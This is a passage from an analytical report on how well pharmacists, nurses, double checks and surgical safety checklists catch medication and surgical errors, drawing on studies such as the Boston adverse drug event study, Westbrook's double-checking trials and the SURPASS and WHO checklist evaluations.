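The difference was smaller in other British hospitals. *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* reports error rates of 7.4 per cent for first-year physicians, 8.6 per cent for second-year physicians and 6.3 per cent for consultants in the PROTECT study of 44,726 prescribed items. In the teaching hospitals, the rate was 8.4 per cent for consultants and 9.4 per cent for first-year physicians. Ashcroft and colleagues also cite a study of nine hospitals that found no difference between grades. Senior physicians therefore seem to make somewhat fewer routine prescribing errors, but not few enough to justify exempting them from the check.

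### Busy days

Pharmacists record fewer errors when they are busier. Tully and Buchan (2009), in *Prescribing errors during hospital inpatient care*, collected data on 38 randomly selected days over 18 months at an 880-bed teaching hospital in north-west England. Pharmacists reviewed 33,012 new orders and found 3,455 errors, in 10.5 per cent of orders. On the busiest days they identified 40 per cent fewer errors than at other times. Each additional chart a pharmacist checked was associated with a 1.9 per cent fall in errors found, after adjustment for factors such as the pharmacist's seniority and the type of ward. If that effect compounds, 20 extra charts would mean about 32 per cent fewer errors found.

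This gives a rough idea of how many errors pharmacists miss, even though nobody knew the total number of errors. If physicians make errors at the same rate on busy days as on other days, and pharmacists record every error they find, then the pharmacists' catch rate on the busiest days is 60 per cent of their rate on other days. It therefore can't be higher than 60 per cent, even if they catch every error on other days. If they catch 59 per cent on other days, as the Dutch pharmacies did with planted errors, they would catch about 35 per cent on the busiest days.

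The second assumption is weaker. A busy pharmacist may correct an error without recording it, which leaves the patient just as safe but the record less complete. A hospital could settle this by planting errors on quiet and busy days.

Tully and Buchan suggest that a hospital short of pharmacists may do best to have them check prescriptions immediately after admission, when they were 41 per cent more likely to identify an error. EQUIP supports this if the aim is to find as many errors as possible, since 13.3 per cent of admission orders contained one, compared with 7.5 per cent of new orders later in the stay. But the odds that an error was potentially serious rather than minor were less than half as high on admission as later in the stay, and more than three times as high for injected drugs as for drugs taken by mouth. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent serious harm might therefore have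 its pharmacists check injected drugs first, particularly heart drugs and hormone drugs such as insulin.

### Joining the ward round

A pharmacist on the ward round can hear physicians discuss a treatment before anyone writes the order. Kessemeier, Meyn and colleagues studied this in a 12-bed surgical intensive care unit in Kassel, Germany, in *A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists' impact on prescribing errors* (2019). They counted each drug once for each weekday they monitored the patient, and called each count a monitored medication.

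In the control phase, a pharmacist reviewed the records of 117 patients after they had left hospital, too late to affect their treatment, and found 1,660 errors in 11,755 monitored medications (14.12 per cent). Two pharmacists then worked on the ward on weekday mornings, reviewing records and raising problems with the senior physician. They emailed the week's errors to the whole department and discussed them with the ward's physicians. In this phase, there were 622 errors in 12,135 monitored medications (5.13 per cent).

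In the last phase, a pharmacist also joined the daily ward round, and the error rate was 3.25 per cent (401 in 12,329). The rate of potentially severe errors fell from 9.87 per cent to 3.11 per cent and then to 1.84 per cent.

The 77 per cent fall combines errors that the pharmacists prevented with errors that they ended sooner, so it does not show that physicians made 77 per cent fewer mistakes. The researchers counted an error again on every day it continued. A wrong dose that nobody noticed for ten weekdays therefore added ten errors, but only one if a pharmacist had it corrected on the first day. The rate would then fall by 90 per cent even though the physician had made the same mistake, although patients still benefit when an error ends sooner.

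The way the researchers confirmed errors also changed. In the control phase, the department's chief physician had to agree that something was an error, and outside experts settled disputes. Once the pharmacists were on the ward, the senior physician in charge decided, and may have been less willing to call their own or a colleague's order an error. The hospital also revised some of its treatment standards after the control phase, and the researchers counted unexplained departures from those standards as errors. Without a comparison ward, the researchers could not separate the effects of these changes from those of the pharmacists' work.

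The extra benefit of the ward round is particularly uncertain. Physicians were already improving before it began. The pharmacists found 348 errors in the first two months of their ward work and 274 in the next two. The further drop in errors, from 5.13 to 3.25 per cent, may be partly because physicians were still learning.

There are still good reasons to expect the round to help. In Kassel, the pharmacist learned things on the round that were missing from the earlier record review, including planned operations and scan results. An order for heparin can look correct in the record, but a pharmacist who hears that the patient will have surgery the next day can ask when to stop it. Hearing why the physicians want an unusual drug should also prevent some needless queries. And the pharmacist can raise a problem before the physician writes the order, so that the physician doesn't have to withdraw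 it.

Pharmacists' work is harder to measure when they join the round. If the pharmacist suggests a lower dose because the patient's kidneys are failing and the physician orders that dose, no error occurs, so the suggestion isn't counted in either the intervention rate or the catch rate. Pharmacists would therefore appear to do less at a hospital that judges them by the number of errors they record. Dropping the later check would be unwise, because the physician can still type the wrong dose after the team has agreed on the right one.

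### Community pharmacies and general practices

Community pharmacists record far fewer problems than hospital pharmacists. In 2000 and 2001, nine pharmacies in an area of Nottingham, England, each spent a month recording problems with the prescriptions they received. The pharmacists dispensed 32,403 items and recorded 196 problems, or about 0.6 for every 100 items. In two-thirds of cases the prescription was incomplete or incorrect, or the product was unavailable. Only 17 problems were potentially dangerous drug combinations.

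The rate ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 per cent across pharmacies, and those that dispensed more items tended to report fewer problems per item. The correlation was −0.69, but there were only nine pharmacies, and the result depends heavily on the two quietest, which had the highest rates. As at Tully and Buchan's hospital, busy pharmacists may have overlooked more problems or recorded fewer of those they found.

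The true number of errors was probably much larger. *Examining variations in prescribing safety in UK general practice* cites a 2012 study that found a clinically important error in one in 20 prescription items and a serious one in one in 550. At those rates, the Nottingham prescriptions would have contained about 1,620 clinically important errors, including 59 serious ones. Even if all 196 recorded problems were clinically important errors, the pharmacists would have found only 12 per cent. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and use different definitions, and some of the 196 problems were not errors. Many errors in general practice, such as a missing blood test, may also be impossible to see from a pharmacy.

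Pharmacists' knowledge of a drug can sometimes make up for not having the patient's record. One Nottingham prescription was for half a tablet of risedronate, a bone drug. The pharmacist queried the dose, knowing that the tablet was coated and should not be split. The hospital physician had intended one whole tablet half an hour before food, but the general practitioner had misread the instruction.

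The PINCER trial took the opposite approach and brought pharmacists into general practices, where they could read the full record. *Description and process evaluation of pharmacists' interventions*, by Howard, Rodgers and colleagues, describes the method. A computer program searched the records of 72 English practices for ten kinds of hazard, such as a beta-blocker (a heart drug that can narrow the airways) prescribed to a patient with asthma. Half the practices, chosen at random, received a list of the patients at risk and written advice. The other half also had a pharmacist for two days a week for up to 12 weeks. The pharmacist reviewed each case, recommended changes, helped carry them out and worked with the staff to prevent new errors.

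Howard and colleagues report that the pharmacists substantially reduced clinically important errors. The other practices had the same kind of list of likely errors, so the trial tested what a pharmacist adds after those errors have been identified. The trial is therefore better evidence on correcting errors than on noticing them. Most of the patients were already taking the drug when the search found them, so the pharmacists were usually correcting errors that had already reached the patient.

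The work was manageable, at 2.7 working days per practice. In the 36 practices with a pharmacist, which had 228,748 registered patients, the searches found 2,038 cases, and each took the pharmacist a median of 20 minutes, including any action taken. Reading every patient's record would have taken far longer but might also have found errors outside the ten kinds that the program searched for.

### Screening software

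Software that screens orders applies rules written by experts. The simplest rule flags a missing entry, such as a prescription with no dose. A range rule checks whether the dose falls between a minimum and a maximum. It would catch many of the unit errors in Xiamen, where the prescribing system did not check for errors automatically. Other rules check for two drugs that a patient should not take together, or compare a drug with the patient's diagnosis, allergies or date of last blood test.

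A rule can detect an omission if it specifies what should have been prescribed. One of PINCER's searches looked for patients with a past stomach ulcer who were taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller without a drug to protect the stomach. But if a physician opens the wrong patient's record and orders an ordinary drug at an ordinary dose, these rules may not catch the error.

The pharmacists in PINCER judged whether each case that the program had found was a real clinical risk. Overall, 72 per cent were, but the share varied greatly between rules:

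| Search rule | Cases found | Judged a real risk |
|---|---|---|
| Amiodarone, a heart drug, without a recent thyroid test | 118 | 95% |
| Beta-blocker in a patient with asthma | 535 | 81% |
| Methotrexate without an instruction to take it weekly | 228 | 32% |
| Warfarin, a blood thinner, without a recent clotting test | 213 | 24% |

In some cases the patient had been tested, but the result was in a scanned letter the program could not read. In others, someone had entered the wrong code. These two problems explained only about 5 per cent of all cases, and for most of the rest the pharmacists gave no specific reason. A hospital or practice should therefore test each rule on its own records before relying on it. If three in four warnings from a rule are false alarms, staff checking them will spend most of that time on patients who are not at risk.

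The share of warnings that flag real risks doesn't measure how many errors the software misses. Measuring that requires test orders with planted errors, as in Klein and colleagues' tests of English hospitals.

Electronic prescribing also prevents some errors and creates others. In EQUIP, electronic orders had 12 per cent lower odds of containing an error than handwritten ones, but the errors in them were no less likely to be serious. Only three of EQUIP's 20 hospitals used electronic prescribing at any stage. In *Pharmacists' interventions in prescribing errors at hospital discharge*, a senior pharmacist judged that 44 per cent of the erroneous discharge orders had errors related to the computer system, though these errors tended to be less severe than the rest.

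Pharmacists may also check less carefully when they know software has already approved an order. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studied a hospital pharmacy in Guangxi, China, that prepares intravenous drugs. In 2018 its software sent unsuitable prescriptions back to the physician, and pharmacists prepared the ones it approved. A panel of pharmacists reviewed video and paper records and identified three main reasons errors got through: the software was out of date, pharmacists had too little time, and they relied too much on the software.

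The pharmacy then made pharmacists responsible for updating the software and reviewing the prescriptions it approved. It also sent physicians feedback on their errors and made them submit most prescriptions a day in advance, which gave the pharmacists more time. From June 2019 to May 2020, the same pharmacists identified improper prescriptions at a significantly higher rate than in 2018.

The pharmacy made these changes together, so the result does not show how much the better software and the second review each contributed. A hospital can find out what its pharmacists add by testing them on planted errors that the software misses.

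## Nurses checking orders and doses

After a pharmacist approves an order, a nurse reads it, prepares the dose and gives it to the patient. The nurse therefore checks both the physician's and the pharmacy's work, and is usually the last person who can stop an error. The figures from a study in two Boston hospitals don't support the popular claim that nurses catch most medical errors, although the claim rests partly on that study.

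### The Boston study

Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, followed adult patients on 11 medical and surgical units of Brigham and Women's Hospital and Massachusetts General Hospital from February to July 1993. Five were intensive care units. According to a companion paper, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), the units had 4,031 admissions in that time.

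Nurse investigators visited each unit at least once a day, asked the staff about possible errors and read every patient's record. When they found a possible error, an interviewer from the same profession as the people involved spoke with them and promised them confidentiality. Two physicians then independently judged each incident. The researchers counted only errors that injured a patient or could have, which left out most harmless ones.

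They found 70 injuries caused by errors and 194 potential adverse drug events, in which the patient escaped injury by luck or because someone stopped the error. Some of these 264 events involved errors at more than one stage, so there were 334 errors in total.

| Stage | Errors | Led to an injury | Not intercepted, but no injury | Intercepted | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's order | 130 | 41 | 26 | 63 | 48% |
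| Transcription | 40 | 2 | 25 | 13 | 33% |
| Pharmacy dispensing | 38 | 4 | 21 | 13 | 34% |
| Nurse giving the drug | 126 | 40 | 84 | 2 | 2% |
| All stages | 334 | 87 | 156 | 91 | 27% |

Of the 63 physicians' errors that staff intercepted, nurses caught 55 and pharmacists caught 8.

The Boston pharmacists caught only 6 per cent of the ordering errors, while the Dutch hospital pharmacies detected 59 per cent of planted errors. But the Boston pharmacists sometimes lacked the laboratory results and clinical details needed to recognise a bad order. The counting may also have favoured the nurses. Both professions reported incidents, but the investigators visited the wards daily, so they probably heard about a larger share of the nurses' catches than of the pharmacists'.

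### What the 86 per cent means

Nurses made 86 per cent of the interceptions in Boston, about 78 of the 91. The Institute of Medicine's *Keeping Patients Safe* (2004) reports the figure correctly, as a share of interceptions. The Truth About Nursing, an advocacy website, cites the Boston study to support its statement that nurses are the professionals most likely to identify and prevent an error. Beside it, the site lists a magazine item titled "Nurses catch most medical errors".

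The Boston results fit the website's own statement, because nurses caught more errors than anyone else, but they do not fit the magazine's title. Nurses caught 55 of the 130 ordering errors, or 42 per cent, and about 78 of all 334 errors, or 23 per cent. Even excluding the 126 errors that occurred when nurses gave the drug, they caught only about 37 per cent of the rest.

Nurses' share of intercepted errors also depends on how well everyone else checks. If the Boston pharmacists had caught nothing, the nurses' share would have risen from 86 to about 98 per cent, although the nurses would have caught no more errors.

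The 42 per cent is uncertain because, as Leape and colleagues acknowledge, they undoubtedly missed some errors. If they missed another 60 in the physicians' orders, the nurses' catch rate would fall to 55 out of 190, or 29 per cent.

Leape and colleagues think the true interception rate may have been considerably higher, because a physician's wrong telephone order left no record if the nurse queried it before writing it down. But the researchers relied partly on staff to report their own catches, and people may be more willing to mention an error they stopped than one they let through.

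Hospital ordering has also changed since 1993. Most of the faulty orders were handwritten, and physicians entered only about 12 per cent of them by computer. Nurses in a hospital with electronic ordering see a different mix of errors, so the 42 per cent figure may not apply there.

### Why a checker's place in the sequence matters

Staff intercepted nearly half of the errors in physicians' orders, about a third of those in transcription and dispensing, and almost none of those made when a nurse gave the drug. A lack of skill alone can't explain the drop at the last stage, because nurses made most of the interceptions at the earlier stages. Nurses could catch other people's errors because they handled the order or the drug afterwards, but nobody routinely handled it after the nurses.

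Leape and colleagues observed that most nurses worked alone most of the time. If a nurse set an infusion pump to the wrong rate, no colleague was responsible for checking the setting. One of the two hospitals had eight types of pump, which made it hard for nurses to become expert in any of them.

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers counted errors. When a physician ordered an overdose and the patient received it, they recorded three errors, one each for the physician, the pharmacist and the nurse, because all three could have prevented it. The nurse's error was missing the physician's, so it could only appear in the table as a failure. The companion paper attributes 34 per cent of the 70 preventable injuries, or about 24, to the administration stage, while Leape and colleagues list 40 administration errors that led to injuries. Most of the difference is probably overdoses and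 similar errors that began at an earlier stage.

However, this double counting can't explain the 2 per cent, because only 55 of the 264 events involved more than one stage. If the researchers counted each event at most once per stage, at least 71 of the 126 administration errors occurred without an error at any other stage. Even if both interceptions were among those 71, the rate would be below 3 per cent, and the companion paper reports a rate of zero.

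Nurses also catch their own errors, and the Boston figures probably leave out most of these, because a nurse who draws up too much of a drug, notices and starts again has little reason to tell anyone. In a later American project, 502 critical-care nurses kept daily logbooks for 28 days and reported catching themselves making an error 350 times. The 2 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how well nurses check their own work, though it is better evidence of how seldom anyone else was in a position to catch their errors.

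To stop more of these errors, a hospital has to add a check between preparing the drug and giving it. A bar-code scanner can do part of this check, but it can't detect whether the nurse has drawn up the right volume.

### Wrong doses and known allergies

Staff caught wrong doses more often than other ordering errors. Physicians ordered 50 of the 95 wrong doses in the study, and staff intercepted 35 of those 50, or 70 per cent. They intercepted 28 of the 80 other ordering errors, or 35 per cent.

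A nurse can check an order for a familiar drug against its usual dose. One physician ordered 1 g of lorazepam, a sedative, instead of 1 mg, and a nurse can see that a thousandfold overdose is wrong without understanding the patient's illness. The ordering errors also included 25 in which the reviewers disagreed with the physician's choice of treatment for that particular patient, and a nurse has no similar standard for judging those choices.

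Nurses' knowledge of doses did not help much when the order was correct and the mistake occurred at the bedside. Staff intercepted two of the 34 wrong doses at the administration stage, and no other errors at that stage.

Physicians also wrote 15 orders for drugs despite a documented allergy to them in the patient's chart. Nurses intercepted 10 of these orders but gave the drug to the other five patients. At one of the hospitals, as many as six people could record an allergy, each in a different part of the record. Whoever stamped a new order sheet was supposed to copy the patient's allergies onto it but rarely did. Physicians sometimes ordered a drug on the line directly below a note of the patient's allergy to it.

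The pharmacy knew only about allergies noted on the orders, but nurses had interviewed patients on admission and written their allergies on the medication sheets. This probably explains at least part of the nurses' advantage over the pharmacists. One of the hospitals later introduced ordering software that warns the physician about allergies before anyone else acts on the order.

In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which researchers planted hazards related to giving an opioid, only 55 per cent of participants noticed a documented allergy, even though they knew they were being tested. Physicians were more likely to notice it than nurses and healthcare assistants, who were more careful about expiry dates and the choice of syringe. If nurses aren't especially good at spotting allergies in a record, the Boston nurses' success is further reason to think that access to the information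 mattered.

### Critical-care nurses

Later studies of intensive care describe many more catches by nurses, but they don't provide a catch rate. *Recovery from medical errors* (2006) draws on incident reports and 150 hours of observing nurses, collected over 147 days in a ten-bed coronary care unit. It reports 142 recovered errors, meaning errors that someone noticed and dealt with before they could do their full harm. Staff intercepted 98 of these (69 per cent) before they reached the patient. The rest reached the patient, but staff prevented or limited the harm.

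The 69 per cent shows how early staff caught the 142 errors. It is not a catch rate, because the 142 include only errors that somebody caught.

The study is more useful for judging how many catches go unrecorded. The observers found 86 of the 142 errors, one for every hour and three-quarters they watched, while reports added only 56 over the whole 147 days. Most catches on that unit evidently went unreported, which makes it more plausible that the Boston researchers missed many.

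The 502 nurses who kept logbooks recorded far fewer catches. Besides their own errors, they noted 367 made by other people, or one per nurse every five and a half weeks. They caught only 43 of these (12 per cent) before the error reached the patient. The nurses filled in the logbooks at home after their shifts and had probably forgotten many of the errors they stopped within seconds, because errors that reach the patient make more work and are easier to remember.

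Other nurses had made 41 per cent of the errors in the logbooks, and physicians' orders accounted for 8.5 per cent. For more than a third, it was unclear who was responsible. Nurses on these units may therefore protect patients from each other's errors more often than from physicians' errors.

*Medical errors recovered by critical care nurses* (Dykes, Rothschild and Hurley, 2010) used a survey and found that nearly a quarter of the errors nurses had helped to prevent were classed as potentially lethal. The same researchers have estimated that a critical-care nurse catches about one error a week. The true share of potentially lethal errors may be lower, because people tend to remember a near-disaster better than a routine correction.

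*Strategies used by critical care nurses* draws on focus groups to describe how nurses find errors. The nurses described eight methods, including knowing the patient, the plan of care, the other people involved and the hospital's policies, as well as asking questions and double-checking. The focus groups can't show how often each method works, but several of the methods depend on familiarity with the patient or the team. A temporary nurse with the same training who has never met the patient would have to do without them. A hospital that often moves nurses between wards may therefore weaken this check without noticing, because the number of nurses and their qualifications stay the same.

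### Two nurses checking the same dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before the first nurse gives them. This adds a check at the stage where the Boston hospitals had almost none. Studies of double checking mostly test whether nurses notice errors in preparing and giving drugs, so they provide little evidence about whether nurses catch physicians' errors.

In a large observational study at a children's hospital in Sydney, researchers counted an error only when a nurse departed from the physician's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy.

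Johanna Westbrook, a patient-safety researcher at Macquarie University, led the study. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses, but nurses did one for only 36, or 1 per cent. For 93 per cent, one nurse gave the other information during the check, such as the drug's name, that suggested what to expect. In an opinion article, *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) uses the study to argue that hospitals should stop making double checks mandatory.

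These checks made no measurable difference. There were 72 errors per 100 doses when two nurses completed the check and 71 when they did not. But only 231 doses went without a complete check, so the comparison is imprecise. After adjustment, the result is compatible with odds of an error from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. The comparison also provides no evidence about independent checks, because the nurses almost never did them.

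For another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines, the hospital let nurses decide whether to ask for a second check. They asked for one on 416 of these doses, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower than when they did not ask. A nurse who asks for a check may have a particular doubt, so the colleague knows where to look. But nurses also asked more often when they were not doing two things at once, which could itself reduce errors. The researchers adjusted for this and other factors but could not measure how unsure each nurse felt.

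Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague made it hard for nurses to follow double-checking policies. Nurses also skipped the check when they thought the risk was low. Reminders, training with feedback and bar-code systems that record each check improved compliance in some hospitals, although few studies tested these measures well. Zhao and colleagues point out that a completed record doesn't prove that both nurses checked independently. A hospital that counts signatures could record almost perfect compliance even if its nurses did very few independent checks, as in Sydney.

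### Earlier comparisons with a single check

Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that double checking by a second nurse reduces errors or harm. Only three of its 13 studies were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double checking, another found no significant difference, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the double-checking procedure.

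PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* objects that six of the review's 13 studies measured compliance without comparing error rates, so they could not show whether double checks work. This is a fair reason not to treat the review as proof that double checks fail, but it isn't evidence that they succeed. The reviewers also counted a small simulation with 43 pairs of nurses as showing no significant association, while PSQH reads it as favouring the double check.

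In the largest of the older trials, three wards of an Australian geriatric unit gave 129,234 doses over 46 weeks. Staff made 2.98 recorded errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks, so about 1,200 double checks prevented one recorded error. But the researchers took the errors from charts and incident reports. In Sydney, where observers watched nurses directly, even the group of doses with the lowest error rate had 29 errors per 100 doses. The drugs, patients and definitions differed, but the geriatric wards probably had many more errors than anyone recorded, and the trial cannot show whether double checks reduced those as well.

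An insulin trial had a more obvious flaw. Nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records of the single-check group. Since people report only a small share of their errors, this made double checking look better than it was. Even so, the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections.

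Westbrook also cites a US pediatric intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Among 4,417 children over 40 months, errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase. This is reassuring, but deaths and length of stay depend on much besides drug errors, so a small drop in the catch rate would probably not show up in them.

### The 2026 simulation

Studies that plant errors avoid most of these problems. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomised simulation trial, also led by Westbrook, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked in pairs in 41 two-hour simulations. They checked some sets of drugs alone and others with an independent double check, and the researchers randomised both the order of the two methods and the sets of drugs.

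The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 opportunities to detect a planted error. They caught 66.3 per cent of the errors with a single check and 77.7 per cent with an independent double check.

If the two nurses' checks had been fully independent, 11.4 per cent of errors (0.337 × 0.337) would have got past both, and the pair would have caught 88.6 per cent. In the trial, 22.3 per cent got past both, about twice as many. The last column below repeats this calculation for nurses with different amounts of experience.

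| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

The experienced nurses' detection rate was within four points of the prediction. The early-career nurses gained nothing from a second check. They caught a smaller share of errors with two nurses than with one, but the difference could be due to chance. Westbrook reports that when working alone, they caught significantly more errors than their experienced colleagues, so they did not lack the ability to find them.

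The overall shortfall may be partly because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. If every nurse missed the same fifth of the planted errors and independently caught 83 per cent of the rest, a single nurse would catch 66 per cent and a pair 78 per cent, almost exactly as in the trial. Adding more nurses would never raise the rate above 80 per cent.

However, hard-to-spot errors alone don't explain the early-career nurses' results well. Even if the second nurse missed exactly the same errors as the first, the pair should still catch 73 per cent, the same as one nurse working alone. A lower figure is due either to chance or to the first nurse checking less carefully when someone else was going to check too.

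The trial found direct evidence of reduced effort, which psychologists call social loafing. The researchers compared how nurses performed alone with how they performed as the first checker in a pair. Early-career nurses caught 26 per cent more errors alone. Across all experience levels, Westbrook reports that individual nurses were 10 per cent less likely to detect an error when working in pairs. Overall, pairs still caught more errors than nurses working alone, because the second check more than made up for the first nurse's reduced effort.

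These figures allow a rough estimate of how much each explanation contributes. If both nurses in a pair caught a tenth fewer errors than they would alone, each would catch about 60 per cent, and together they would catch 84 per cent if their checks were independent. Reduced effort would then account for about five of the 11 missing points, and errors that are hard for everyone to catch would account for about six. The estimate assumes that the second nurse's effort falls as much as the first's, which the comparison did not test.

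The reason early-career nurses were more affected is less clear. They may have trusted the other nurse to find anything they overlooked, or deferred to someone more senior. Deference is also a problem when a nurse has to challenge a physician. A hospital could investigate by telling nurses afterwards which errors they had missed as first checker and testing whether the gap shrinks.

Nurses on a real ward would probably catch fewer errors than those in the trial, whichever method they used. Participants had more than one opportunity to detect an error for every two doses, so they soon had reason to expect errors. In Boston, Leape and colleagues estimated about five serious errors per 10,000 doses, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare. Most of the nurses in the trial also said independent double checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

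### What a second nurse costs

In Sydney, each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, not including the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague. The researchers estimated that this came to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often nurses make errors with the drug in question. Suppose one dose in 20 contains an error. Raising the catch rate from 66.3 to 77.7 per cent would then catch 0.57 more of the five errors in every 100 doses. At 6.4 minutes per dose, the second nurse would spend about 19 hours for each additional error caught. If only one dose in 200 contained an error, it would take about 190 hours.

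It may be reasonable to spend nineteen hours to stop a tenfold overdose of an opioid, but not to stop a vitamin tablet given in the wrong form. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving double checks for higher-risk situations and providing the staff and space to do them properly. Westbrook would let nurses decide when they need one. A hospital could combine the two proposals by requiring a double check for a short list of dangerous drugs and making it optional for the rest. The results by nurses' experience suggest that the hospital should test whether the required check helps its newest nurses before relying on it.

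## Surgical checklists, site checks and instrument counts

In the operating theatre, one member of the team, usually a nurse, reads questions from a checklist while the others stop work and answer aloud. Few of the questions require a surgeon's knowledge. Staff catch many errors this way, but researchers disagree about how much the checklist reduces complications and deaths.

### The three pauses of the WHO checklist

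The best-known list is the World Health Organization's 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist. In its manual for hospitals, WHO (2009) recommends that one coordinator lead the team through three pauses. The coordinator is often the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area around the patient.

During the pause before the anaesthetic, the nurse and the anaesthetist must be present, but the surgeon need not be. The patient confirms their name, the operation, the site and consent. The coordinator looks for the surgeon's mark on the skin and asks the anaesthetist the remaining questions. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse each confirm the patient, operation and site. They then each state their concerns. Before the patient leaves the theatre, the nurse reads out the counts and the specimen labels, and the team discusses the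 patient's recovery.

The items do three different jobs:

| Pause | Compare facts | Prompt a step | Start a discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | Patient, operation, site, consent, skin mark, allergies | Equipment and drug check, oxygen monitor, preparations for a difficult airway or heavy bleeding | None |
| Before the first cut | Patient, operation and site again | Antibiotic within the last hour, sterility check, scans on display | Introductions, risky steps, expected blood loss, each profession's concerns |
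| Before leaving the theatre | Sponge, needle and instrument counts, specimen labels, name of the operation done | Reporting of faulty equipment | Plans for recovery |

The prompts help staff catch omissions, which are hard to see in a written order. A nurse with the list knows to ask about the antibiotic even if nobody has mentioned it. The discussion items have no correct answer to check against, but they help when one person's plan reveals a gap in another's, as when the surgeon expects heavy bleeding and the anaesthetist has not arranged for blood. In a routine case, the manual allows the surgeon to say only that the case is routine and how long it will take, which gives the others little to react to. The checklist has no item on whether the patient needs the operation.

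According to the manual, the coordinator can and should stop the team from moving on until it has dealt with each item. WHO warns that this may irritate colleagues and advises hospitals to choose the coordinator carefully. If an essential scan is missing before the first cut, however, the surgeon decides whether to go ahead without it.

### SURPASS, from admission to discharge

By the time the team looks for that scan, the patient is already under anaesthetic. The Dutch Surgical Patient Safety System (SURPASS) moves many checks earlier, when there is still time to fix a problem. Its checklists follow the patient from admission to discharge, and the ward physician, nurse, surgeon, anaesthetist and operating assistant each complete their own part. *Effects of a Safety Checklist on Surgical Patient Outcomes* (Jenkins, 2011) reports that earlier studies had placed 53 to 70 per cent of surgical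 errors outside the operating theatre. The lists therefore also cover test results before the operation and prescriptions and instructions at discharge.

De Vries, Hollmann and colleagues (2009), in *Development and validation of the SURgical PAtient Safety System (SURPASS) checklist*, had observers follow 171 high-risk operations to find out whether the checklist's items matched what goes wrong in practice. The observers saw 593 departures from the intended process, about 3.5 per operation. Of the departures that a checklist could cover, 96 per cent corresponded to an item. This figure describes only what the list contains, and staff can still overlook an error that the list mentions.

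### What staff record as intercepted

Six Dutch hospitals later collected 6,313 completed SURPASS checklists. For each item, the user could choose "not applicable", "yes" or "intercepted by checklist". Users recorded at least one interception on 2,562 checklists (40.6 per cent) and 6,312 interceptions in all, an average of one per checklist. After adjustment for the number of items and how fully staff completed each part, interceptions were more frequent before and after the operation than during it. A list used only in the theatre might have caught some of the earlier incidents, but the records cannot show how many.

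These counts also do not show how many of the incidents mattered. A nurse ticks the same box for a missing scan that she would have fetched ten minutes later anyway as for a mark on the wrong knee. Not all of the errors are surgeons' errors, since nurses, anaesthetists and ward physicians are responsible for many of the steps. The catch rate cannot be calculated either, because if a user ticks "yes" without looking, the missed error is not recorded.

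### Complications and deaths before and after

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the WHO checklist in eight hospitals, each in a different country, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They first recorded complications under existing practice and told each hospital where its care fell short. The hospitals then introduced the checklist over a week to a month. Complications fell by more than a third and deaths by nearly half.

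The main trial of SURPASS, published in 2010, added a comparison group. Jenkins reports that six hospitals introduced the lists over nine months while five similar hospitals did not. Complications fell from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients in the six hospitals and did not change significantly in the other five.

Staff recorded about 100 interceptions per 100 checklists, while complications fell by 10.6 per 100 patients. Even if the interceptions caused the whole fall, they would have prevented only about one complication for every ten interceptions.

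Ontario provided a much larger test, because from July 2010 it required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with those in the three months after. Across 101 hospitals, neither complications nor deaths fell significantly.

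A year later, Arvid Haugen and colleagues in Norway published a stepped-wedge trial, in which every unit eventually adopts the checklist, in random order. Five surgical specialties at two hospitals took part. Complications fell substantially. Deaths also fell overall, but chance could explain that drop.

| Study | Operations or patients, before and after | With complications | Died | Comparison |
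|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 3,733 and 3,955 | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% | None |
| SURPASS trial | 3,760 and 4,364 | 15.4% to 10.6% | 1.5% to 0.8% | Five other hospitals |
| Urbach and colleagues | 109,341 and 106,370 | 3.86% to 3.82% | 0.71% to 0.65% | None |
| Haugen's 2015 trial | 2,212 and 2,263 | 19.9% to 11.5% | 1.6% to 1.0% | Units that started later |

### Why the results differ

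The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect like the one in the eight hospitals, where complications fell by a third. Its results are compatible with the odds of a complication being at most 10 per cent lower after the checklist was introduced. The odds of death could have been up to 20 per cent lower. If the observed difference in deaths was real, Ontario's checklists prevented one death in about 1,700 operations.

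Ontario's patients were also at lower risk. About 61 per cent of the operations were day surgery and a fifth were on the eye, so there was less harm to prevent. But Urbach and colleagues separately analysed patients who stayed in hospital, and complications did not fall significantly among them either. The complication rates came from administrative records, which may miss some cases, but the comparison would still be fair if they missed the same share before and after the checklist was introduced.

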